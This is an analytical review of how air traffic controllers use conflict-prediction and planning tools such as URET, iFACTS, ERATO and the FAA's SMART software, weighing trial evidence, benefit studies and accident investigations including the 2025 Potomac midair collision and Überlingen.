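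Controllers did take up some functions readily. They could store frequently used alternative routes and apply one to a flight with a single click, and Corker and colleagues report that controllers universally appreciated this wherever the software offered it. URET also helped radar controllers see which flights would soon need coordination with a neighbouring sector, and gave planning controllers a wider view of approaching traffic. These functions saved work immediately, whereas examining an alert took extra work for an uncertain benefit.

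### MITRE's case for reliable alerts

MITRE's conclusion three years earlier was much more favourable. Rozen, who worked there, reported a consensus from evaluations at Indianapolis and Memphis that URET's alerts were reliable and the tool was useful. By May 2001 the prototype had accumulated almost a million sector-hours of daily use.

The million-hour total measures how long the tool was switched on. Running 22 hours a day from February 2000 to May 2001, it would log about 10,000 hours in each sector. A hundred sectors would therefore reach a million hours even if no controller looked at an alert.

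Rozen also measured how accurate the predictions were, using two five-hour recordings of traffic, each with more than 5,000 flights. The recordings contained too few real losses of separation to test the probe directly, so MITRE measured how far aircraft strayed from their predicted paths. It then used those errors to calculate how often URET would give an alert for imaginary pairs of aircraft flying at 480 knots.

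The chance of a false alert was about 50% for a pair of aircraft that would actually pass just over 5 miles apart, and about 1% for a pair that would pass 15 miles apart. Misses were much rarer. Five minutes before the closest approach, URET would have missed about 6% of encounters at exactly 5 miles and about 0.5% of those in which the aircraft would have met. URET showed serious conflicts about 10 minutes ahead on average.

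The 50% figure is not the share of alerts that were false. If passing distances were spread evenly and the chance of a false alert fell in a straight line between the two figures, about a third of the serious alerts would be false. The share would be higher in a working sector, where real conflicts are rare.

More importantly, these rates leave out errors in predicted height, which MITRE measured separately. Controllers complained most about aircraft that were climbing or descending, so the calculation omitted the main source of their distrust. MITRE also excluded some flights with very large errors, such as those that had circled in a holding pattern without a clearance in the computer. This was reasonable for comparing versions of the software, but controllers saw the alerts for those flights too.

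Rozen accepts that such measurements do not show whether an alert is useful to a controller, and that the results depend especially on how many clearances controllers enter. The disagreement with Corker and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. URET could predict horizontal positions well for aircraft whose instructions were in the computer, and still give many useless alerts in a busy sector where controllers had not entered their instructions.

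The favourable opinions are harder to reconcile with what Corker and colleagues saw. The early evaluators had helped MITRE shape the tool, and they may have liked it partly for its flight list. Bolic and Hansen report that controllers in the first trials agreed that URET was accurate enough for planning and said it should replace paper strips. Controllers at later centres had no part in the design and may have received less training. Corker and colleagues visited Indianapolis and three other centres, but they don't give separate figures for Indianapolis.

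MITRE also ran URET on past losses of separation to find out whether it could have prevented them. URET gave an alert early enough for a controller to act if the two aircraft had been on conflicting paths for some time, but not if a controller had caused the conflict with a late and mistaken clearance. In those cases, a trial plan might have revealed the mistake beforehand. Either way, the controller would have had to read the alert or make the trial plan, and few controllers did so in 2004.

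### Where the savings came from

The FAA judged URET mainly by its benefits to airlines. The agency's best-known measure was the distance route changes saved each day, which rose from about 500 miles per centre in May 1999 to more than 4,000 miles one year later. Bolic and Hansen point out that this measure included every sideways route change entered in the main computer, including those controllers made without URET.

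The one-click link also arrived during that year. Before then, a controller might have given a pilot a shortcut by radio without typing it in. If the link led controllers to record more of the shortcuts they were already giving, the measured savings would have risen even though aircraft flew just as far.

Two other FAA measures support this doubt. The extra distance aircraft flew within each centre, compared with a straight line, rose slightly instead of falling. At Indianapolis it rose from 5.5 to 5.8 miles per flight. The FAA also tracked the length of flights between ten pairs of cities for two years. Routes through Memphis became about 2 miles shorter out of roughly 730, but this trend was only marginally significant. Routes through Indianapolis did not change significantly.

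One of the interviews by Corker and colleagues gives another example of a misleading count. One centre was recording four times as many entries as the others, and the FAA found that URET was failing to process some messages there, so controllers had to enter changes twice. The higher count was therefore not a reliable sign that they used the tool more.

Bolic and Hansen tried to measure the benefit more reliably. They compared flight times from February to July 1999 with those from the same months of 2000. They did this for flights that crossed the Indianapolis or Memphis centres and, to control for nationwide changes, for flights that crossed neither.

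The first analysis compared average times for 539 city pairs with routes through the two centres and 859 without. It found no difference in time spent in the air, but total time, including delay before departure, improved by about 0.6 minutes per flight relative to the control group. The second analysis modelled individual flights and allowed for distance, direction and airport. It estimated an improvement in total time of 0.5 to 3.3 minutes, depending on the month, most of it before take-off. In five of the six months, flights also spent 12 to 31 seconds less in the air.

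To explain how a tool for en route controllers could reduce delays at the departure gate, Bolic and Hansen suggest that a centre with a better view of approaching traffic can accept aircraft closer together. Without that view, it asks neighbouring centres to space them out, and the restriction can pass back from centre to centre until flights have to wait on the ground. Controllers may also have been able to redirect flights around storms more quickly. The estimated benefit was largest on days with long delays, which fits both explanations.

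These results provide little evidence about the conflict probe itself, because both centres had been using it daily since 1997. The differences between the two periods were the one-click link and the number of hours the tool ran. The link made trial plans more useful, since a controller could send a successful one directly to the main computer, but it also made every other route change easier to enter.

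A rough calculation suggests that route checks could not explain all of the savings. If each flight crosses four sectors in a centre, controllers would check the route of about one flight in 13 at the rate that Corker and colleagues observed in 2004. To cut flying time by an average of 15 to 30 seconds per flight, each check would have to save between 3 and 7 minutes, or about 26 to 52 miles, and a single shortcut seldom saves that much. However, Bolic and Hansen calculate that the FAA's own measure of the savings came to only 0.6 to 0.9 miles per flight at Indianapolis, which would require each check to save only 8 to 12 miles. Controllers may also have checked routes more often in 2000, when the prototype was new.

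The benefit study also has weaknesses. Its June model used more than 840,000 flights, but they came from only 60 days, and flights on the same day share the same weather. On one stormy day in February 2000, flights through the two centres spent almost 6 minutes longer in the air than on a comparable day a year earlier, while other flights spent 3 minutes longer.

Comparing July 1999 with July 2000 provides a rough check on the method. Controllers already had the link for most of July 1999, so the comparison should show little effect beyond any from the longer hours. Yet in the model, flights through the two centres improved by 1.3 minutes on days with moderate delays and got worse by 2.7 minutes on days with the longest delays. Differences of this size can evidently arise for reasons that have little to do with URET. The overall pattern still suggests that URET had some benefit, but its size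 is uncertain.

### The probe in the present system

URET's list and conflict probe are now part of the FAA's main en route computer system, under the name En Route Decision Support Tool. The FAA's orders require controllers to use the list but give them latitude over the probe's alerts.

The MITRE study *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (Hall, Grigg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the list is still the more important of the two in daily work. Researchers spent about 60 hours observing the Seattle, Oakland and Miami centres in April and May 2025. They used these observations and discussions with staff to build detailed models of 633 tasks, 368 of which belong to the radar and planning controllers.

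In the researchers' model, a controller deciding whether to accept a flight from another sector consults the radar display and the electronic list. The researchers describe testing a solution to a conflict with the conflict probe as optional. The controllers they watched often judged possible conflicts by drawing routes and projected paths on the radar display. These controllers also put rings around aircraft to remind themselves which ones might come too close.

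The task list for radar and planning controllers includes noticing a short-term conflict alert, judging whether it is valid, suppressing it, and mentally projecting an aircraft's path. It has no separate task for responding to an alert from the probe. This is only weak evidence that controllers ignore the probe's alerts, because much of the list comes from earlier descriptions of the job, and a general task such as identifying conflicts could involve the probe. Hall and colleagues wanted to model the whole job and did not count how often controllers used each tool.

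Controllers at Oakland who handle flights over the Pacific use a different system. Hall and colleagues describe these controllers, by contrast, as paying sustained attention to its conflict alerts. The oceanic task list includes testing a resolution and evaluating the result of a conflict probe. The evaluation is listed as a step in updating a flight plan, just before the controller sends the new plan.

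American controllers therefore use conflict prediction when the work depends on it. Over the ocean, they mostly have no radar picture to show them conflicts, and messages to pilots can take time to arrive, so they have to plan separation well in advance. They also change flight plans through the computer, so checking for conflicts adds little effort. Over land, a controller can look at the radar and speak to the pilot without using the probe at all. The oceanic controllers still used their own judgement, and looked for other altitudes when they disliked the ones the software suggested.

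For controllers who handle traffic over land, one remedy would be to show probe alerts on the radar display, where a controller working alone would see them. In the FAA's 2016 simulation, in which each controller worked alone, these alerts made controllers faster, but observers rated their awareness of the traffic lower. Controllers who now neglect the probe could therefore come to rely on it too much.

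## What service providers, unions and controllers report

Controllers can give reasons for their actions that recordings and observers would miss. American controllers told Corker and colleagues that they disregarded URET's alerts because so many were false. A log of mouse clicks would have shown only that they did not open the alerts. Testimony is a much less reliable guide to how often people follow advice. In Westin and colleagues' Swedish experiment, for example, controllers' stated preferences did not match how they had solved the conflicts.

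Most published accounts also come from people with an interest in the outcome. A service provider has spent years and a lot of money on its tool, and the manufacturer wants more orders. A union wants a say in new equipment and wants to protect jobs. Controllers who take part in trials have sometimes helped to design the tool they are judging. These accounts may still be true, but a remark that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, for example when a developer admits that its tool's alerts were a nuisance.

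### Eurocontrol's trials

After two years of field trials at the Maastricht, Malmö and Rome centres, EUROCONTROL declared its conflict probe a success, and *Flight International* reported the agency's view that the trials had proven the tool's value for planning. *Air Traffic Control Tools Assessment* (Noskievič and Kraus, 2017) reports that the first trials, in 1998, had been highly unsatisfactory. In simulations two years later, controllers took to the probe quickly, but false alerts reduced their trust in it. They also thought some predicted conflicts would not occur in real traffic, because neighbouring sectors, which the simulations left out, would have coordinated the flights beforehand.

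EUROCONTROL's presentation of the field trials, *European Medium-Term Conflict Detection Field Trials* (Kauppinen, 2002), is more cautious than its announcement and gives detailed results only for Rome. There, a trial team used the probe in shadow mode, on live radar and flight data, alongside the team working the sector with the existing system. In 24.5 hours the probe reported 257 conflicts and another 99 encounters that it classed as risks. Of the conflicts, 54 disappeared within 10 seconds, and planning controllers "lowlighted" 95, marking them as no problem.

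These 95 dismissals are evidence that the team consulted the probe, because a controller has to assess a conflict before dismissing it. The team dismissed one conflict every 15 minutes, while the American controllers Corker and colleagues watched opened one URET alert every six hours. But the Rome team was there to test the tool, and would probably have consulted it less on an ordinary shift.

The team also rated five aspects of its trust in the system, such as reliability and understandability, on a scale from 0 to 20. The mean was 10. Ratings were generally higher on the fifth day than on the first, but only the rise in understandability was statistically significant. A few days' practice evidently helped the controllers understand the probe, but there is no clear sign that they came to think it more reliable. Kauppinen does not give the number of participants, and if the team was small,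 the test could easily have missed a real increase.

EUROCONTROL mainly wanted to share work more evenly by moving some of it from the radar controller to the planning controller. In Rome, however, the trial team reported a higher workload than the operational team. Kauppinen blames limited training, experimental equipment and controllers' use of their usual methods alongside the new ones, and expects the workload to fall in an approved system. These reasons are sensible, but the trial did not test them.

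Controllers in Rome liked the concept of the probe but expected problems, including over-trust and a loss of skill, if future controllers stopped monitoring the traffic themselves. Kauppinen reports that the trials revealed no new safety risks. However, the safety analysis may have covered only faults in the tool, and 24.5 hours of trials is too short for controllers to lose a skill.

In the later, "advanced" sessions, the team became less tolerant of the probe's faults and found most of its limitations, including errors caused by wind. Controllers who like a tool in an early demonstration may therefore think less of it once they use it under more demanding conditions.

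### Karlsruhe's probe and France's ERATO

Germany's Karlsruhe centre introduced a conflict probe in 2011, as part of a new system that had been in development since 1996. Noskievič and Kraus report that the probe gave very many false alerts at first. After engineers improved the predictions, false alerts fell below 5%, and controllers reported 90% satisfaction with the system.

The 5% is ambiguous. If fewer than 5% of the alerts are false, the Karlsruhe probe is far better than the FAA's, for which engineers put the share at 75% to 90%. If the software wrongly flags fewer than 5% of harmless pairs, most of its alerts could still be false. The invented probe described earlier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pairs, and only 16% of its alerts were true. Noskievič and Kraus don't give the number of controllers who answered, the question they answered or their satisfaction before the improvement.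 The history suggests, but doesn't establish, that better predictions won the controllers over.

Controllers' opinions about how many false alerts are acceptable don't necessarily predict how they respond to alerts. Noskievič and Kraus write that the European specification for the short-term conflict alert requires that fewer than 30% of alerts be false, and that controllers would like fewer than 5%. Nearly half the alerts in Wickens and colleagues' recordings were false, but there was no sign that controllers neglected the true ones.

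France's ERATO (en-route air traffic organiser) dates back to the traffic growth of the 1980s. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the tool is meant to help controllers detect and monitor problems, so that they have more attention left for solving them. ERATO dims flights that don't matter to a particular situation, projects the paths of the others, and lets the controller place reminders on the map. If it dims all but four of the 20 aircraft on a screen, the controller has six pairs to compare instead of 190.

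When ERATO dims flights, the controller still makes the decision but depends on the software to dim the right flights. If it dims an aircraft that matters, the controller may be less likely to notice that aircraft than on an ordinary display. Bowden and colleagues found a similar effect when highlighting failed.

The French centres at Brest and Bordeaux brought ERATO into service only in the mid-2010s, at least 25 years after work on it began, together with an electronic replacement for paper strips. The delay is only weak evidence that controllers disliked ERATO, because a centre has to replace much of its equipment before such a tool can work.

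The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists 23 countries and the Maastricht centre as having implemented the solution. France is not on the list, so the list probably covers centres with similar functions rather than copies of ERATO. The partnership exists to develop and promote such tools, and its list doesn't show how often controllers dim a flight.

### iFACTS at Swanwick

NATS planned iFACTS because it was running out of other ways to handle more traffic. A centre can split a busy sector in two, but every split adds handovers between controllers. Before the launch, the general manager at Swanwick told Flight International that further splitting had become counterproductive in busy areas. At the time, NATS expected to introduce the tool in winter 2008–9, and its software supplier described the system as 85% of the way to being operational. Controllers were already trying it in the development department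 and commenting on the interface. iFACTS entered service at the end of 2011, about three years late.

NATS published its first results in 2013 and commented on safety two years later.

| Subject | What NATS reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An average gain of 15% in 2012, and up to 40% in some sectors, without extra staff or new routes | How it calculated capacity before and after |
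| Delay | 1.4 seconds per flight in 2012 for delays attributable to NATS, the lowest since the mid-1990s | How much of the improvement came from iFACTS |
| Safety | A significant improvement in the first year | Any figure |

Service providers set their own capacity limits, so by raising capacity 15%, NATS showed it was confident its controllers could handle more aircraft. A sector that used to accept 40 aircraft an hour would accept 46, or 56 with the largest gain. Because conflicts grow roughly with the square of the traffic, controllers working at the new limits would face about a third more conflicts at 46 aircraft an hour and nearly twice as many at 56. If they handled that safely, it would be good evidence that iFACTS helps.

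They probably did not have to often, because the average delay was only 1.4 seconds per flight. That is equivalent to one flight in a thousand waiting 23 minutes and the rest having no delay, so demand can rarely have exceeded the limits that year. British traffic was also still below its level before the 2008 financial crisis, which would have reduced delays with or without a new tool.

No one can assess the safety claim without numbers, because losses of separation are rare enough that chance greatly affects the yearly count. A centre that expects 20 a year would have about 11 to 29 in most years even if nothing changed.

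NATS developed iFACTS and applied for a patent on its displays, so it had good reason to publicise a success. But in its 2015 article, NATS also warned that automation can mislead and confuse controllers, that errors can go unnoticed in large databases, and that no such system is likely to be infallible.

### Why iFACTS may have succeeded where URET did not

One explanation for the difference is that controllers at Swanwick need iFACTS for every clearance, whereas American controllers could do their work without reading URET's predictions. At Swanwick, a controller who wants to change an aircraft's level, heading or speed can try out the change on screen before speaking to the pilot. The software also recalculates the aircraft's path after each new clearance, so the controller has to enter every clearance to keep the predictions right. With URET, checking a route was an extra task that controllers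 seldom took on.

This design could also break the vicious circle of missing entries and false alerts that Corker and colleagues described. On the iFACTS graph, the symbol for a pair can change colour within seconds of an entry, so the controller soon benefits from making it.

American controllers over the Pacific provide some indirect support, since they too work through the computer and pay close attention to its conflict alerts.

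A busy controller using iFACTS could give a clearance by radio, type it in afterwards and never look at the graph of predicted conflicts. The system would then be a replacement for paper strips, which is largely what URET became. NATS describes what iFACTS allows controllers to do but has not published how often they do it. Comparing the time of each entry with the time of the radio call would show whether controllers usually check a clearance on the system before giving it.

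The gain in capacity is weak evidence that the predictions help controllers. Swanwick's 15% gain may have come from the predictions rather than from replacing paper strips, because URET also replaced strips and Bolic and Hansen found little sign that it let American controllers handle more traffic. But American centres may have used the benefit to work without a planning controller instead. Karlsruhe reported a gain of 11%, but its conflict probe arrived as part of a new system, so the probe's share of the gain is unknown.

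Controllers may plausibly have taken up iFACTS because they need it for each clearance, but two other explanations fit the evidence about as well. One is that iFACTS supports the controller who gives the instructions, a position every sector has, while URET gave its alerts to the planning controller, whom many sectors lacked. The other is that iFACTS may make better predictions, since its software is more than a decade newer than the URET prototype.

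### Control and understanding

Controllers' objections often concern who makes the decision. In *Tipping Point*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2012) surveyed controllers and found that they accepted automation until it moved decisions away from them. Such a survey measures attitudes to a description of a tool, and people who object to losing control may still give it up when they are busy, as Homola's results suggest.

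Few studies have compared what operators say about an installed system with what they do. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) did so for British railway signallers who work with automatic route setting, software that sets the points and signals for each train according to the timetable. Signallers can let it run or intervene to change the order of trains. The researchers observed experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each, coded their activities, and gave them a questionnaire about trust.

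Rail signallers behaved very differently even when their workstations and traffic were similar. Those who intervened often differed significantly from those who seldom did on some aspects of trust. The signallers' trust depended most on how well they understood the automation, whereas in laboratory studies trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is.

The Rome ratings are consistent with this result, because understanding was the only aspect that clearly improved with practice. Understanding might matter more at work than in a laboratory because a participant who spends an hour with an aid can learn little except how often it is wrong, while an operator who has used it for years can learn when it is wrong and step in only then. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, and controllers showed it when they doubted URET mainly about climbing and descending aircraft.

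The comparison has limits. Route setting acts unless the signaller stops it, so it is more like NASA's software that sent resolutions directly to aircraft than like a conflict probe. Trains also follow fixed tracks and can stop and wait, which gives a signaller more time to recover from a mistake. The study can't show whether understanding the software leads people to trust it, or whether people who already trust it make more effort to understand it.

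### SMART and the two-hour warning

On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract for new traffic management software to Air Space Intelligence, which already supplied route-planning tools to airlines. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), covers two systems. One will supply data to the FAA's national command centre, which balances traffic across the country. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), uses that data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

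Earlier, while three companies were still competing for the work, Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, made the software sound like a conflict probe with a very long range. He said a controller would get a notice suggesting a slight change to one aircraft's path. According to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the controller could then remove the conflict "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens".

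No software could reliably do this for two particular aircraft. Over two hours, the 14-knot error from the earlier example puts an aircraft 28 miles from its predicted position, more than five times the required separation. Many of the flights would also still be on the ground, and a departure five minutes late shifts the position of an aircraft flying 8 miles a minute by 40 miles.

When the FAA writes that SMART identifies "conflicts", it seems to mean clashes between schedules and available capacity. Software can predict two hours ahead that a sector will be too full. If 50 flights were due to enter a sector in an hour when it could accept 40, SMART could recommend that some of them leave later or take another route. The controller would then have fewer aircraft to handle, but would still have to find any conflict between them.

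Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, drew this distinction in April. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said in remarks quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, adding that controllers had lacked a system for managing the national airspace before the day begins. Daniels was apparently not replying to Duffy, but his remarks describe the software more accurately. The union has an interest in insisting that people separate aircraft, but the FAA agrees. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency calls the software a planning layer and says that controllers remain responsible for separation.

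SMART, the system that went into service, is also a planning tool. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it launched on 21 September for FAA traffic managers, who regulate the flow of flights but do not separate them. It began in the Washington area, and on 10 November the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes how the software uses more than 200 data streams to produce scheduling recommendations. Operations experts decide whether to pass these on. After a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide on 13 November, the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause and said it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

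BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that specialists in Washington check SMART's recommendations before control facilities receive them, and that local controllers can then refuse them. Although the software now covers every centre, many controllers may never see its display.

The FAA's main evidence of success is that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) repeats these figures without explaining how they were calculated. The total is fewer than four flights a day, and the savings depend on what the FAA assumes each flight would otherwise have done. The count also leaves out recommendations that staff rejected, so the 180 flights could represent 90% of 200 recommendations or 10% of 1,800.

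In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override. They also asked the FAA to pause the system, citing research on people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice. According to the letter, the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation before any national deployment. The evaluation would have ended on 20 December, but the national expansion came after 50 days.

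The published accounts contain almost nothing from the people who use SMART. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports the union's statement that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation. The complaint is about how the FAA introduced the system, and is compatible with Daniels's earlier support for its purpose. By contrast, the union had negotiated terms for URET before that tool went into wider service. The October letter, which comes from critics of the project, cites several anonymous sources who say frontline staff heard about SMART's launch only days ahead or not at all.

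Twenty-four House Democrats sent a second letter on 24 November, citing reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the deployment. The FAA declined to comment publicly. If staff fear retaliation, those with doubts will be the least likely to speak, so any favourable comments from users will be hard to interpret.

The nearest available evidence from users comes from Alaska Airlines, whose dispatchers plan flights with Flyways, an earlier product from the same company. In *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), a manager at the airline recalls that the dispatchers were sceptical until they understood that Flyways would only offer suggestions, and that they quickly accepted it once they saw the results. This fits the surveys of controllers, since the dispatchers still made the decisions and could see what they gained.

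But the account comes from a manager at an airline that helped to build the product, and the airline's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. It claims to save tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. At the FAA's rate of 80 gallons for 10 minutes, a million gallons equals only about 2,100 hours. Dispatchers plan routes for one airline and do not separate aircraft, so their experience is more relevant to the FAA's traffic managers than to controllers resolving conflicts.

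## Accident investigations and incident reports

Accident investigators have the radar tracks, alerts and radio calls from the same event, and they can ask the controllers what they saw and heard. Other researchers usually have to collect these kinds of evidence separately. However, accident investigators study only events that ended badly. Confidential incident reports cover many more events but in much less detail.

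### Twenty-six seconds in the Washington tower

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter flying down the Potomac River collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), failures of airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army contributed to the accident. The conflict alert is a small part of the account, but investigators timed it to the second.

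The helicopter crew had reported that they could see the jet and asked to use visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye and choose their own distance. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

Most of the timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The distance at the start of the alert comes from *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), by Brian Soper, the board's air traffic control specialist.

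| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 miles away, and approves visual separation |
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert begins, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells them to pass behind it, but a microphone keyed in the helicopter blocks most of the instruction |
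| A few seconds later | The crew report the aircraft in sight, and the controller approves visual separation again |
| 5 seconds | Another airliner calls, and the controller is dealing with it when the aircraft collide |

The controller reacted about six seconds after the alert began, partly because he or she was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. In the European incidents that Aveneau and colleagues analysed, controllers averaged about 10 seconds. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cites a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. A slow reaction caused by too many false alerts therefore can't explain much of what went wrong.

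The controller may not have been reacting to the alert. According to the analysis that Homendy presented to Congress, the controller recalled noticing the conflict during his scan, but he also said that after the alert had gone off, he saw the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. Both may be true, since an alert can direct a scan without the controller remembering it. Allendoerfer and colleagues could not tell from recordings alone whether controllers were reacting to alerts, and in this case interviews did not settle the question either.

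The supervisor did not recall the alert. According to Homendy, the assistant controller remembered hearing it while she was writing notes about the helicopters. The summary of the assistant controller's interview in the NTSB's final report mentions the controller's radio calls but not the alert.

### A question instead of an instruction

FAA rules required the controller to issue a safety alert, which gives the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend immediately. He first asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. Their answer could not reveal their mistake, because they believed, or at least said, that they did. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. Homendy says some helicopter pilots habitually reported distant traffic in sight before they had found it, and thinks the instructor on board probably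 did the same.

Investigators attribute the controller's question about whether a crew could see the other aircraft to workload. Asking this takes less thought than working out the aircraft's direction and distance and choosing a manoeuvre. The investigators conclude that a proper safety alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

There was very little time for a safety alert to work. Cardosi, Aveneau and their colleagues found that the radio exchange takes about 11 seconds on average and that pilots take about 10 to act. At that pace, an instruction given 20 seconds before the collision would have taken effect about a second too late. An alert might still have worked, because pilots can start to turn before they finish replying and the word "immediately" should make them act faster, but everyone would have had to respond faster than usual.

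The jet's own collision-avoidance system could not make up for this. It warned the pilots of nearby traffic 19 seconds before the collision, but it withholds cockpit advisories close to the ground, and the airline's rules forbade pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. An earlier alert in the tower would have given everyone more time, but it would also have produced more nuisance alerts at an airport where helicopters and airliners routinely passed close to each other.

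### One controller, twelve aircraft

The tower had separate positions for airplanes and helicopters, but they had been combined since 15:40, about five hours before the collision, and one controller was working both. Under local procedures, the helicopter position should normally have been separate between 10:00 and 21:30. Soper traces how this rule weakened from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" in 2024.

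The tower had enough people to separate the positions, including three qualified controllers on a break. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. He spent 60% of the last two minutes talking or listening on the radio. He told the NTSB that he had started to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, but that the traffic became manageable when one or two helicopters left. He would have asked for a second controller if two more had arrived.

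The supervisor remembered the tower handling one helicopter at a time, but the recordings show three to five on frequency at each point the investigators counted in the last 20 minutes. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break. The investigators concluded that the positions should have been separate, and that a controller working only helicopters might have given the crew an earlier and more useful warning. Some of the tower's controllers had preferred to combine the positions because then they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

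Corker and colleagues found a similar problem with URET, whose alerts were of little use in sectors that had no planning controller to read them. The Washington alert had a sound and a flashing label, which made it much harder to overlook. But someone still had to judge what it meant and choose an instruction, and the only person who could was already busy with other aircraft.

### The same signal for every conflict

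The tower's alert consists of a sound, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list. Three calculations can trigger it: one for aircraft on straight paths, one for manoeuvring aircraft and one for aircraft already close together. The alert is the same in all three cases, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

In the 18 minutes before the accident, the system gave five separate alerts. Over the last half hour, the alert sound was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Controllers told the NTSB that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, or for conflicts they had already dealt with.

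In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the board's human performance specialist, Katherine Wilson (2026), lists desensitisation to alerts as a concern. Homendy supports this with the FAA study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, including its estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, but the study's recordings did not show desensitisation. Homendy also writes that a majority of alerts got no response, but the figure she gives, 44%, is for terminal facilities. Including en route alerts brings it to 51%.

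The board's formal finding is more cautious, since it does not claim that false alerts had made this controller ignore a true one. The board concludes that showing controllers how severe a conflict is would reduce their mental effort and probably speed up their reactions to the most critical alerts. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) therefore asks for "more salient and meaningful alerts to controllers based on the severity of the conflict" (recommendation A-26-20). Recommendation A-26-21 asks the FAA to "provide training to controllers on its use" once the agency has improved the system.

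The accident only partly supports these recommendations. Faster recognition could have saved at most six seconds. In the experiment by Kearney and colleagues, a spoken alert saved 2.6 seconds, which would have been a tenth of the warning time in Washington. A more urgent alert might have helped more if it had led the controller to give an order instead of asking a question, but nobody has tested this.

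The design of such an alert is also unsettled. An FAA manager testified that the software could use different colours or sounds depending on which of the three calculations triggered the alert. Those differences would not quite correspond to severity. Two aircraft flying close together side by side may be in no danger, while two others several miles apart may be on a collision course. Visual separation makes the problem harder, because a helicopter about to pass safely behind a jet may at first look on radar much like one whose crew has not seen the jet.

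### The response from the FAA and Congress

The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May 2026, the last of the 90 days the board had allowed. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the agency considered seven recommendations fully addressed, planned to complete more than half by the end of 2027 and promised an update on all of them by 31 May 2027. The news service described many of the answers as vague and mentioned no decision about the conflict alert. The next day, the FAA (2026) stated that it was still evaluating how to address the recommendations it had not yet acted on.

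In his prepared testimony, *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told senators about staffing, new equipment and the SMART planning software but did not mention the conflict alert. He also gave senators a sheet on the status of 35 recommendations, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript (2026).

In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace, so controllers there must now keep them a fixed distance apart. This may indirectly improve the alert, because if fewer aircraft are allowed to pass close to each other, a larger share of the remaining alerts should concern real problems.

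The ALERT Act, as summarised in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026), would require the FAA to convene a task force of controllers, human factors specialists and others to plan improvements to the alert, taking nuisance and false alerts into account. The text published by the U.S. Congress after the House passed the bill still included the task force. The task force would have a year, the FAA would then have eight months to respond with a plan, and the plan would run for two years. If each step took the full time, controllers would wait nearly four years for the finished system.

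House and Senate negotiators have since agreed on a combined aviation safety bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The task force provision will become law only if the final text keeps it and Congress passes the bill.

### Überlingen and the missing alert

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

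One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested. Technicians were doing maintenance on the radar system, which was running in a reduced mode without the visual short-term conflict alert. According to the BFU, the controller did not know the visual alert was missing. The audible alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room reported hearing it.

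The controller was also guiding a delayed airliner towards a nearby airport, and had trouble phoning that airport because the main telephone system was down for maintenance too. A controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, whose own alert was working, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision. He tried repeatedly to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

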